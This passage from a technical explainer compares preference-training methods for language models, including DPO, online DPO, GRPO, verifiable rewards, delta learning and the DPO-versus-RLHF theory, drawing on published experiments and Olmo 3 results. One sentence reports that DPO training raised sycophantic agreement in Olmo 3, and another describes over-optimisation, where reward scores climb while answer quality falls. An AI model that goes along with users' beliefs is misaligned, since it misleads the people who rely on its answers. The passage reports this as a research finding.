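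### How much fresh answers help

All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline runs used the same judges as the others, so the comparison isolates the effect of drawing answers from an up-to-date policy. The team trained separate models for mathematics and chat. The table's Math500 column covers the mathematics models, and the other two columns cover the chat models.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
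|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved results on Math500 and AlpacaEval by about half as much as online DPO did. The choice of loss mattered less than the choice between offline and online training. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval but higher on Arena-Hard, and on Math500 the differences between the online and semi-online methods were about as large as the measurement error. Gorbatovski and colleagues had also found only small differences among offline losses based on the gap.

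The generator also doesn't need new weights at every step. In mathematics, a generator up to 100 steps out of date worked as well as a current one. For chat, training was too unstable with 100 steps between updates, perhaps because the 1,000 prompts ran out after 32 steps. A longer interval between updates saves time because many machines can write and score all the answers for that interval in parallel.

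The study used only one starting model. Its offline runs used only that model's own answers, so a better offline dataset might have narrowed the gap. The chat scores come from language models, which may share some of the reward model's biases.

Training on new answers makes the model's output less varied. In the online and semi-online mathematics runs, the policy's next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer tokens, and a loss term meant to prevent this did not work reliably. Lanchantin and colleagues could not tell whether offline DPO has the same effect, because in the offline runs they measured only the answers of the unchanged generator.

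They also trained one model on both kinds of prompt, using the checking program for mathematics and the reward model for chat. It scored 57.3% on Math500, compared with 58.7% for the mathematics specialist, and 65.6% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 62.8% for the chat specialist. A model trained on mathematics first and then on chat instead reached 78.8% on AlpacaEval but dropped to 33.3% on Math500.

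### Best samples, GRPO and checkable rewards

DPO is one of several ways to simplify RLHF. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, show that supervised fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO all compute gradients of the same form. If the policy has not changed since it wrote the answers, each answer $y_i$ contributes

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

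to the update, where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. The DPO gradient has this form as well, with βw for the preferred answer and −βw for the rejected one, where w is the weight on the pair.

GRPO takes a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage from the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only answer A is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Answer A gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table compares this method with others, using a beta of 0.1 for DPO at the start of training.

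| Answer | Reward | Fine-tuning on the best answer | Online DPO | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

Only the signs and proportions within a column matter, because developers choose a separate learning rate for each method.

Fine-tuning on the best sampled answers discards the rejected ones. It needs only ordinary supervised fine-tuning and a judge to select the answers, but it never directly makes a bad answer less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a new round of fine-tuning on the resulting model's best outputs, and then reinforcement learning again.

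Online DPO uses one correct and one incorrect answer and discards the other two. This seems to lose little. Lanchantin and colleagues found no substantial change when they averaged the DPO loss over every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer.

GRPO uses all four answers and replaces the value model's prediction with their average reward. It requires sampling several answers to every prompt, though sampling more than eight brought no improvement in the Meta team's experiments. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

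Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy. If half of a group's answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the advantages. If one answer in 16 is correct, it is 0.24 and the division multiplies them by about four. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) leave out the division for this reason. Their Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have published weights, training data and code. They also removed GRPO's KL penalty, and report that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation.

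Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use a learned reward model. To train Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used one program to compare mathematical answers with the known solution, another to run code against tests, and a third to check whether answers followed instructions such as a required format. No such program can check whether advice is good, so for general chat they had another language model, Qwen3 32B, score each answer between 0 and 1.

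These simplifications are independent of each other. The Meta team used GRPO with a learned reward model for chat, and DPO with a checking program for mathematics.

### Pairs from weaker models

Offline DPO depends on the quality of its pairs. Developers often have several models answer each prompt and use a strong language model to rate the answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes using this method for the earlier OLMo 2 models, pairing the answer that had the highest average rating with one of the others. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on ten tests from 36.9 to 40.6 for the model with 1 billion weights, and from 61.7 to 68.8 for the one with 32 billion.

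Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the preferred answers needn't be better than what the model can already write. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when both are worse than its own.

They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

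| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it far beyond them in the direction that the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones, until almost every word was a new heading. This supports the hypothesis, but also shows how far DPO can overshoot when every pair differs in the same way.

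In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which beforehand scored 57.2 on average over 11 tests. For each prompt, they marked an answer from a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model as better than one from the 1.5-billion-weight version. This training raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which drew on much larger models and about $10,000 worth of ratings by GPT-4o, raised the starting model's average to 63.0. The average still rose to 59.3 when the preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-weight model, which itself scored only 45.8, and the rejected ones from a 0.5-billion-weight model.

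This method needs no judge, because the label follows from which model wrote the answer. GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5% of the time.

With 21 pairs of Qwen models, the gains from a larger difference between preferred and rejected answers levelled off once the average difference was about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Training on the 72-billion-weight model's answers as preferred and those of the 32- or 14-billion-weight model as rejected made the trained model worse. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during those runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing good answers, because even the rejected ones were much better than the model's own.

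They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier, in which each model is a direction in space, and models closer to the correct direction are more accurate. Suppose two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the correct direction, and the student has 0.6. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse, but training it to prefer the better teacher's labels over the other's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 towards the correct one. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, those errors rarely line up with the student's own, so a limited amount of training helps, but too much teaches the student the teachers' errors.

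### When two models write all the pairs

The proof treats the teachers' errors as mostly harmless noise. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, object that two fixed models also differ in habits that have nothing to do with quality. If the larger model uses some feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at that feature can identify the preferred answer with an accuracy of

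$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model's answers are the preferred ones, and it uses bullet points in 80% of them while the smaller model uses them in 30%, then guessing which model wrote an answer from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the policy to use bullet points. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this bias.

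In answer pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset with many generators and a judge. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length but formatted them differently. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting features such as bold text told their answers apart with a score of 83%, where 50% is guessing, and it separated another pair of models perfectly.

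Curci and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different answers. Judged answers from many models raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points. Answers from only two models lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several choices of model pair. During DPO training, OLMo 2 ranked the two-model answer pairs far more accurately than the judged pairs, which suggests that it was learning patterns typical of each model.

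Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised Gemma2-2B's average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points, but Mistral-7B did not improve. Curci and colleagues did not remove the suspicious features and retrain, so they have not shown directly that these features caused the poor results.

Their findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data using answers from only two models, and repeated this on a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. The two studies trained different models and used different generators, and either difference could matter. Ettinger and colleagues found both kinds of data useful when they trained a 7-billion-weight development version of Olmo 3.

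| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's judged pairs | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs with newer generators and a newer judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Two-model pairs only | 57.6 |
| Two-model pairs and improved judged pairs | 60.4 |

Newer generators alone did not help, probably because nearly all their answers were good, so the pairs had little contrast. To limit length bias, the team also removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

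A higher average can hide side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the DPO stage more than doubled how often the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 showed sycophantic agreement, or going along with what a user believes. Training on the two-model pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the judged pairs alone did.

### How open developers combine the stages

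Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then offline DPO, then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The version that reasons before answering used about 2.3 million examples for fine-tuning, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues used the model with 7 billion weights to test what each stage contributed.

| Stages | Average score |
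|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| All three | 74.1 |

Fine-tuning a similar model on the preferred answers alone lowered its average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The DPO model was also more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. That makes it a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce correct answers that the model samples. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

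The 32-billion-weight model that answers without reasoning first scored 8.2% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition before DPO, 23.3% after it, and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2% to 69.7% with DPO, then fell to 59.8% with reinforcement learning.

DPO also took much less computation. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, a full search over learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 processors per run. Reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team later continued it for another 21 days on 224 processors. During reinforcement learning, the model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about five times as much computing power as the training steps.

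Some developers have adopted this recipe. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used 259,922 preference pairs, the same number as Olmo 3's non-reasoning version. In *WILDTRACE*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) reran the three stages on the Olmo 3 base model and called the combination typical of current practice. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a small model whose developers first trained it to imitate a stronger one, then ran DPO briefly, and then alternated between reinforcement learning and brief supervised fine-tuning.

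Others go straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes this approach, as does *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which reports only 200 steps of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia kept a separate stage for human preferences but used RLHF. This stage came after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and software engineering.

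Nvidia's later models add on-policy distillation, which needs neither preference pairs nor a reward. The model in training writes an answer, and a specialised teacher model computes the probability of each token in a single forward pass. The difference between the two models' probabilities is the advantage for that token, so tokens on which they agree have no direct effect. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes using several teachers, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) places distillation after reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. Some test scores peaked after a few steps and then declined, so Nvidia had to limit this stage too.

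## What can be lost without a separate reward model

In theory, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over answers, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that both methods reach their exact solutions rather than estimates from a finite dataset. Real training meets none of these conditions, and since 2024 researchers have worked out what each method loses as a result.

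### A network that cannot represent the best policy

A language model has billions of weights, but there are vastly more possible answers, so its weights can produce only a small part of all possible policies. The best policy for a given reward is usually not among them. Statisticians call an estimation problem misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of candidates. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that in this case DPO is not guaranteed to improve the model.

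With unlimited labels, the DPO loss for one prompt equals, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}\big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers i and j, $p_{ij}$ is the true probability that people prefer i, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability implied by the implicit reward. If some set of weights makes every term zero, the counts don't matter. If none does, DPO fits the most frequent comparisons best, at the expense of the others. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection: DPO finds the point nearest to the true reward among those the network can express, with the counts determining how distance is measured.

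Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single weight, t. The probabilities of the answers are proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. At the start t is 0, so each answer has probability one third. Raising t makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, so the policy cannot raise both relative to the third. The first answer's implicit reward is βt above the third's, and the second's is βt below it. The true rewards of the first two answers are 1 and 2 above the third's, so no value of t can match them.

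If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO fits those comparisons and brings βt close to 1, so with a beta of 2, t rises to about 0.5. RLHF with the same policy and beta, using the true rewards, instead lowers t to −0.33.

| Answer | Reward | Probability at the start | After DPO (t = 0.5) | After RLHF (t = −0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
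| Second | 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.13 |

DPO has made the best answer the least likely and lowered the average reward, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Likelihood displacement is milder because the preferred answer still becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

DPO fails in this example only if the dataset is lopsided. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, DPO moves t in the wrong direction only when comparisons between the first and third answers outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1. If the pairs come from the starting policy, all three kinds are equally common and DPO moves t to −0.21. The example also favours RLHF by assuming that the reward model has learned the true rewards. With limited labels, a reward model trained on few comparisons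 involving the second answer might misjudge it too.

### AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an adjustable number δ, which training adds to its implicit reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l \big)$$

The program discards these offsets after training. If they were unconstrained, they could account for all the labels and the policy would learn nothing, so a second term in the loss penalises any combination of offsets unless the average of $\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the reference model's answers is zero. Adding a combination that meets this condition to the rewards would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves the weights. The offsets can therefore absorb only the part of the reward that the network cannot express.

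In the example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities at the start are 1, −1 and 0, so the penalty forces the first two answers to have the same offset. This shared offset cancels when the two answers are compared, so the second answer's advantage of 1 must come entirely from the policy. That requires 2βt = −1, or t = −0.25 at a beta of 2. Setting the shared offset 1.5 higher than the third answer's makes the other two comparisons fit exactly, so how often each pair is compared no longer affects the result. This value of t is close to RLHF's −0.33, and the two converge as beta grows, which is the case the theory covers.

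Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback, which has little to do with such questions, or on preference pairs made from some of the MMLU-Pro questions. They then measured how often the model answered correctly.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
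| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro pairs | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

They also measured how often three models gave the correct or preferred answer a higher probability than the other one. AuxDPO raised this rate more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data. It also did clearly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if DPO's problem is having too few adjustable weights. But a separate offset for each answer may also absorb labelling errors, and these experiments don't separate the two effects. AuxDPO also needs gradients from the reference model, and for large models it enforces the restriction on the offsets only approximately, one batch at a time.

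### Which of the two models is too weak

In RLHF, the policy network may be unable to represent the best policy, and the reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out whether RLHF or DPO does better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judged each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

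| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Tie | DPO is as good or better |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is as good or better | Either can win |

Online training does not always improve DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a case with a good reward model and a limited policy in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective. If the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, offline DPO performs as well as RLHF, and online DPO can outperform both.

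They tested the main cases with GPT-2-large, treating an existing classifier of harmless text as the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO did better. The models were small and artificially weakened, so the experiments support the reasoning but don't show which case applies to a large model.

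Shi and colleagues think that the policy is more often the limiting factor, because it has more to learn. A reward model only has to score finished answers. A policy picks one token at a time, so at every point it has to capture how well the reference model would complete the answer after each possible next token. This target depends on both the reward and the reference model's behaviour, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

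A complicated target also takes more data to learn. In a constructed task with two-token answers, the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The squared error of the best reward model shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is 69, so DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. The reward model's result relies on a fitting procedure that looks for a small set of features, which ordinary training does not do. Still, Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on between 1,000 and 9,000 real pairs, and the separate reward model did better when data was scarce.

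Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also depends on an unstated condition, that the best RLHF policy gives preferred answers the higher probability. This policy shifts the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities from its value in the reference model by the reward gap divided by beta. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than that, the best policy still favours it.

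Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases, but their own formulas suggest otherwise for a policy that can represent any distribution. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the DPO loss is lowest at RLHF's best policy, whichever answer that policy favours. Both methods have this weakness because it comes from the KL penalty. To fix it, Yang and colleagues add a constraint to the RLHF objective that pushes the preferred answer above the rejected one. They call this constrained preference optimisation, which is unrelated to the older contrastive method with the same initials.

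### Answers that the pairs leave out

A preference pair directly constrains only its own two answers. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the danger with a reference model that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO cannot learn such a policy, because the KL penalty on an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite.

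A probability of exactly zero breaks an assumption of the equivalence theorem, so this example alone proves little about real models. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, where the pairs covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it computes its KL penalty on answers the policy has just written.

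Theorists call this problem coverage. Raheja and Pochhi's survey describes a result by Song and colleagues from 2024: to guarantee the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that covers the answers of every policy that training might consider, whereas online reinforcement learning only needs data that covers the answers of the best one. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure how badly a dataset covers a policy π with the coefficient

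$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that the answers in the dataset came from. Suppose that half of the answers to a prompt in the dataset are of type A and one in a thousand is of type B. A policy that always gives A has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives B has a coefficient of 1,000. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient. If the best policy gives A, a method that needs to cover only that policy can use the figure of 2. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst policy, so it uses 1,000, even though nobody wants answer B.

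DPO can fail even with good coverage if the network is limited. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, the starting policy gives every answer a probability of one third, but DPO still goes wrong because of how often each pair occurs. Reinforcement learning can go wrong too, because it gets no new human labels for the new answers it samples and depends on the reward model to judge them correctly.

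### Longer training, worse answers

Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback with DPO. After each pass through the data, they measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's on AlpacaEval 2. For every model, the win rate rose over the first few passes and then fell sharply. This is over-optimisation, in which the training loss keeps improving while the answers get worse. Pipano and colleagues had seen a similar decline in their summaries.

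Stopping training early is an obvious remedy, but the developer has to know when to stop. Barla and colleagues found that the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the one that wrote the best answers. The held-out loss depends on how the model ranks existing answers, not on what it writes, so a developer has to sample answers at several points in training and have someone judge them. This brings back some of the work that DPO saves.

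RLHF also suffers from over-optimisation. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the reward model's scores keep rising while true quality peaks and then declines. According to Barla and colleagues, both DPO and RLHF treat an estimated reward as if it were certain. If two answers have almost equal estimated rewards but the data contains much less evidence about one of them, the other is the safer choice. Both methods favour the answer with the slightly higher estimate, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

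Their method adds caution by splitting the dataset and training a separate small adapter on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. When the model generates an answer, the program takes the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives that answer, then rescales. The example here leaves out a correction for differences in scale. Suppose two policies give three answers these probabilities.

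| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The second policy gives answer R the highest probability, but the combination rarely produces it because the first policy gives it a low probability. Barla and colleagues prove that this method needs to cover only the policy it is compared with, although the proof applies to policies that can represent any distribution. In practice they apply the rule token by token, because working with whole answers is slow.

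With two or three policies, the win rate rose and then stayed level instead of collapsing. It peaked at 76.1% against the original model for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 69.7% for DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term. For Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2% and 72.4%. With too many parts, each policy had too little data, and the results got worse for two of the models. The method also makes generation slower and produces a combination of policies rather than a single set of weights that a developer could train further.

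### How well the implicit reward ranks new answers

After DPO training, the implicit reward can score any answer, so one can compare it with a separate reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion weights, using the same UltraFeedback pairs and the same loss. They then counted how often each kind ranked new pairs correctly.

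The separate reward models usually did better on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and also when the answers were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, whose subject matter is further from the training data, the implicit reward did as well or better. The implicit reward is therefore more sensitive to changes of wording, rather than less accurate in general.

A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the answer, and two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of specific tokens. Training raises the implicit reward of "Paris is the capital" by making those tokens more likely, which may leave the reward of a paraphrase with other tokens unchanged or even lower it. Razin and colleagues prove that, in simplified settings, the implicit reward fails on tokens absent from training,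 while a separate reward model succeeds if the representations are well organised.

They also ruled out the popular explanation that a DPO model judges answers less well because it also has to write them, which is often harder than recognising a correct one. The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, so the model can recognise a correct answer without being likely to write it. At a beta of 0.1, raising a correct answer's score by 1 point means multiplying its probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If that probability started at one in $10^{30}$, the answer would still be far too unlikely for the model to write.

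Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Pythia-1B on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, slightly better than the separate reward model's 98.0%, but the model that provided the implicit reward wrote no correct routes.

### Preferences that run in circles

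Some preferences fit no reward. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate this problem from the limits of the network. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that people prefer one answer and the probability that they prefer the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores. For three answers A, B and C, the differences from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must therefore add up to zero.

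Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 73% of comparisons. The log-odds are about 1 for each pair and add up to 3, but the differences between scores around a cycle must add up to 0. The best-fitting scores are therefore equal for all three answers, which predicts 50% for every pair and gives an average loss of 0.693. A predictor that treats each pair separately could reach 0.582.

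Preferences can also violate the condition without forming a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C in 73% of comparisons each, the order is consistent, but the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Wills and colleagues square this sum and average it over random triples of answers to get the triangle-curl, which is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula. They prove that enlarging the network can remove the error due to its limited size, but not the error due to the triangle-curl. A separate reward model has the same limit because it also gives each answer one score, so RLHF has no advantage over DPO here.

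One way to avoid this problem is to train without scores. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies and searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the circular example, that policy gives A, B and C equally often.

### The comparisons of 2024

Two large comparisons in 2024 found that PPO did better than DPO, reversing the result of the original DPO experiments. In the first, published in April, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue and Code Llama models on programming contests, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied. The table shows their other main results. For iterative DPO, the model generated new answers, and a reward model or the tests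 labelled them.

| Test | Fine-tuning only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score on the same prompts | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems, Code Llama 34B | 3.9% | | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

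DPO made the models about as safe as PPO did, but less helpful. On CodeContests it failed completely, and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. With a common implementation and a small batch size, it lowered the score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised the score to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. The smallest Code Llama gained nothing from PPO even with these changes.

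*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, June 2024) compared the methods more evenly. It started from the 13-billion-weight Tülu 2, which averaged 56.8 over 11 tests, and gave both methods the same preference pairs from five sources.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
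| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but that lead came entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. DPO lowered the safety score much further than PPO did on that data. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

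Shi and colleagues later argued that DPO beat PPO in 2023 because PPO had a weak reward model, and that PPO won in 2024 because it had a good one. This fits the programming results, where tests supplied nearly perfect rewards. It does not fully explain the 2023 result, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true scores. Poor tuning probably played a part, given how much PPO gained from tuning in the experiments of Xu and colleagues.

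DPO's failure on programming problems also looks less like a general property of the method than it did in 2024. For APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the base model, and often had to use a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer because all five were wrong. Online DPO later did about as well as GRPO in mathematics when Lanchantin and colleagues sampled answers throughout training and skipped problems without both a correct and an incorrect answer.

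### What the simpler method still offers

The theory describes what can go wrong, but most of it doesn't estimate how often. In the like-for-like comparison by Ivison and colleagues, using offline DPO lowered scores by less than one point on average, but DPO training is simpler and takes much less compute. For Olmo 3's largest reasoning model, DPO took hours, while reinforcement learning took days.

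The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. Across 14 preference datasets, Tülu 2's average test score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Improving the separate reward model, the main thing that RLHF has and DPO lacks, helped mostly with school mathematics. When Ivison and colleagues enlarged the reward model from 13 to 70 billion weights, PPO's accuracy in that subject rose from 53.0% to 58.0%, but its average over all tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

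Xu and colleagues, who were arguing for PPO, also showed how much DPO improves when the data suits the model. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. When they fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO, the figure rose to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8% and also made the model much more helpful. Dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but erased that gain in helpfulness, because the model had learned from those pairs which of two safe answers was more useful.

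## Why these methods need write access to the weights, and who can grant it

DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling from the training loop. It still updates the policy, so someone has to be able to change the model's weights and run the result. Developers who train their own models have this access, but most users of the strongest models only send text to a provider and get text back.

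### What one DPO step requires

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide to the company's training services, describes an invented firm that wants its support assistant to sound enthusiastic. In one preference pair, a customer asks when a gadget will arrive. The preferred answer is full of emojis and exclamation marks. The rejected one is "Provide your order number for delivery status." A gradient step on this pair requires four things:

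1. The log-probabilities of both answers. The answers already exist, so an interface that returns probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated is not enough.
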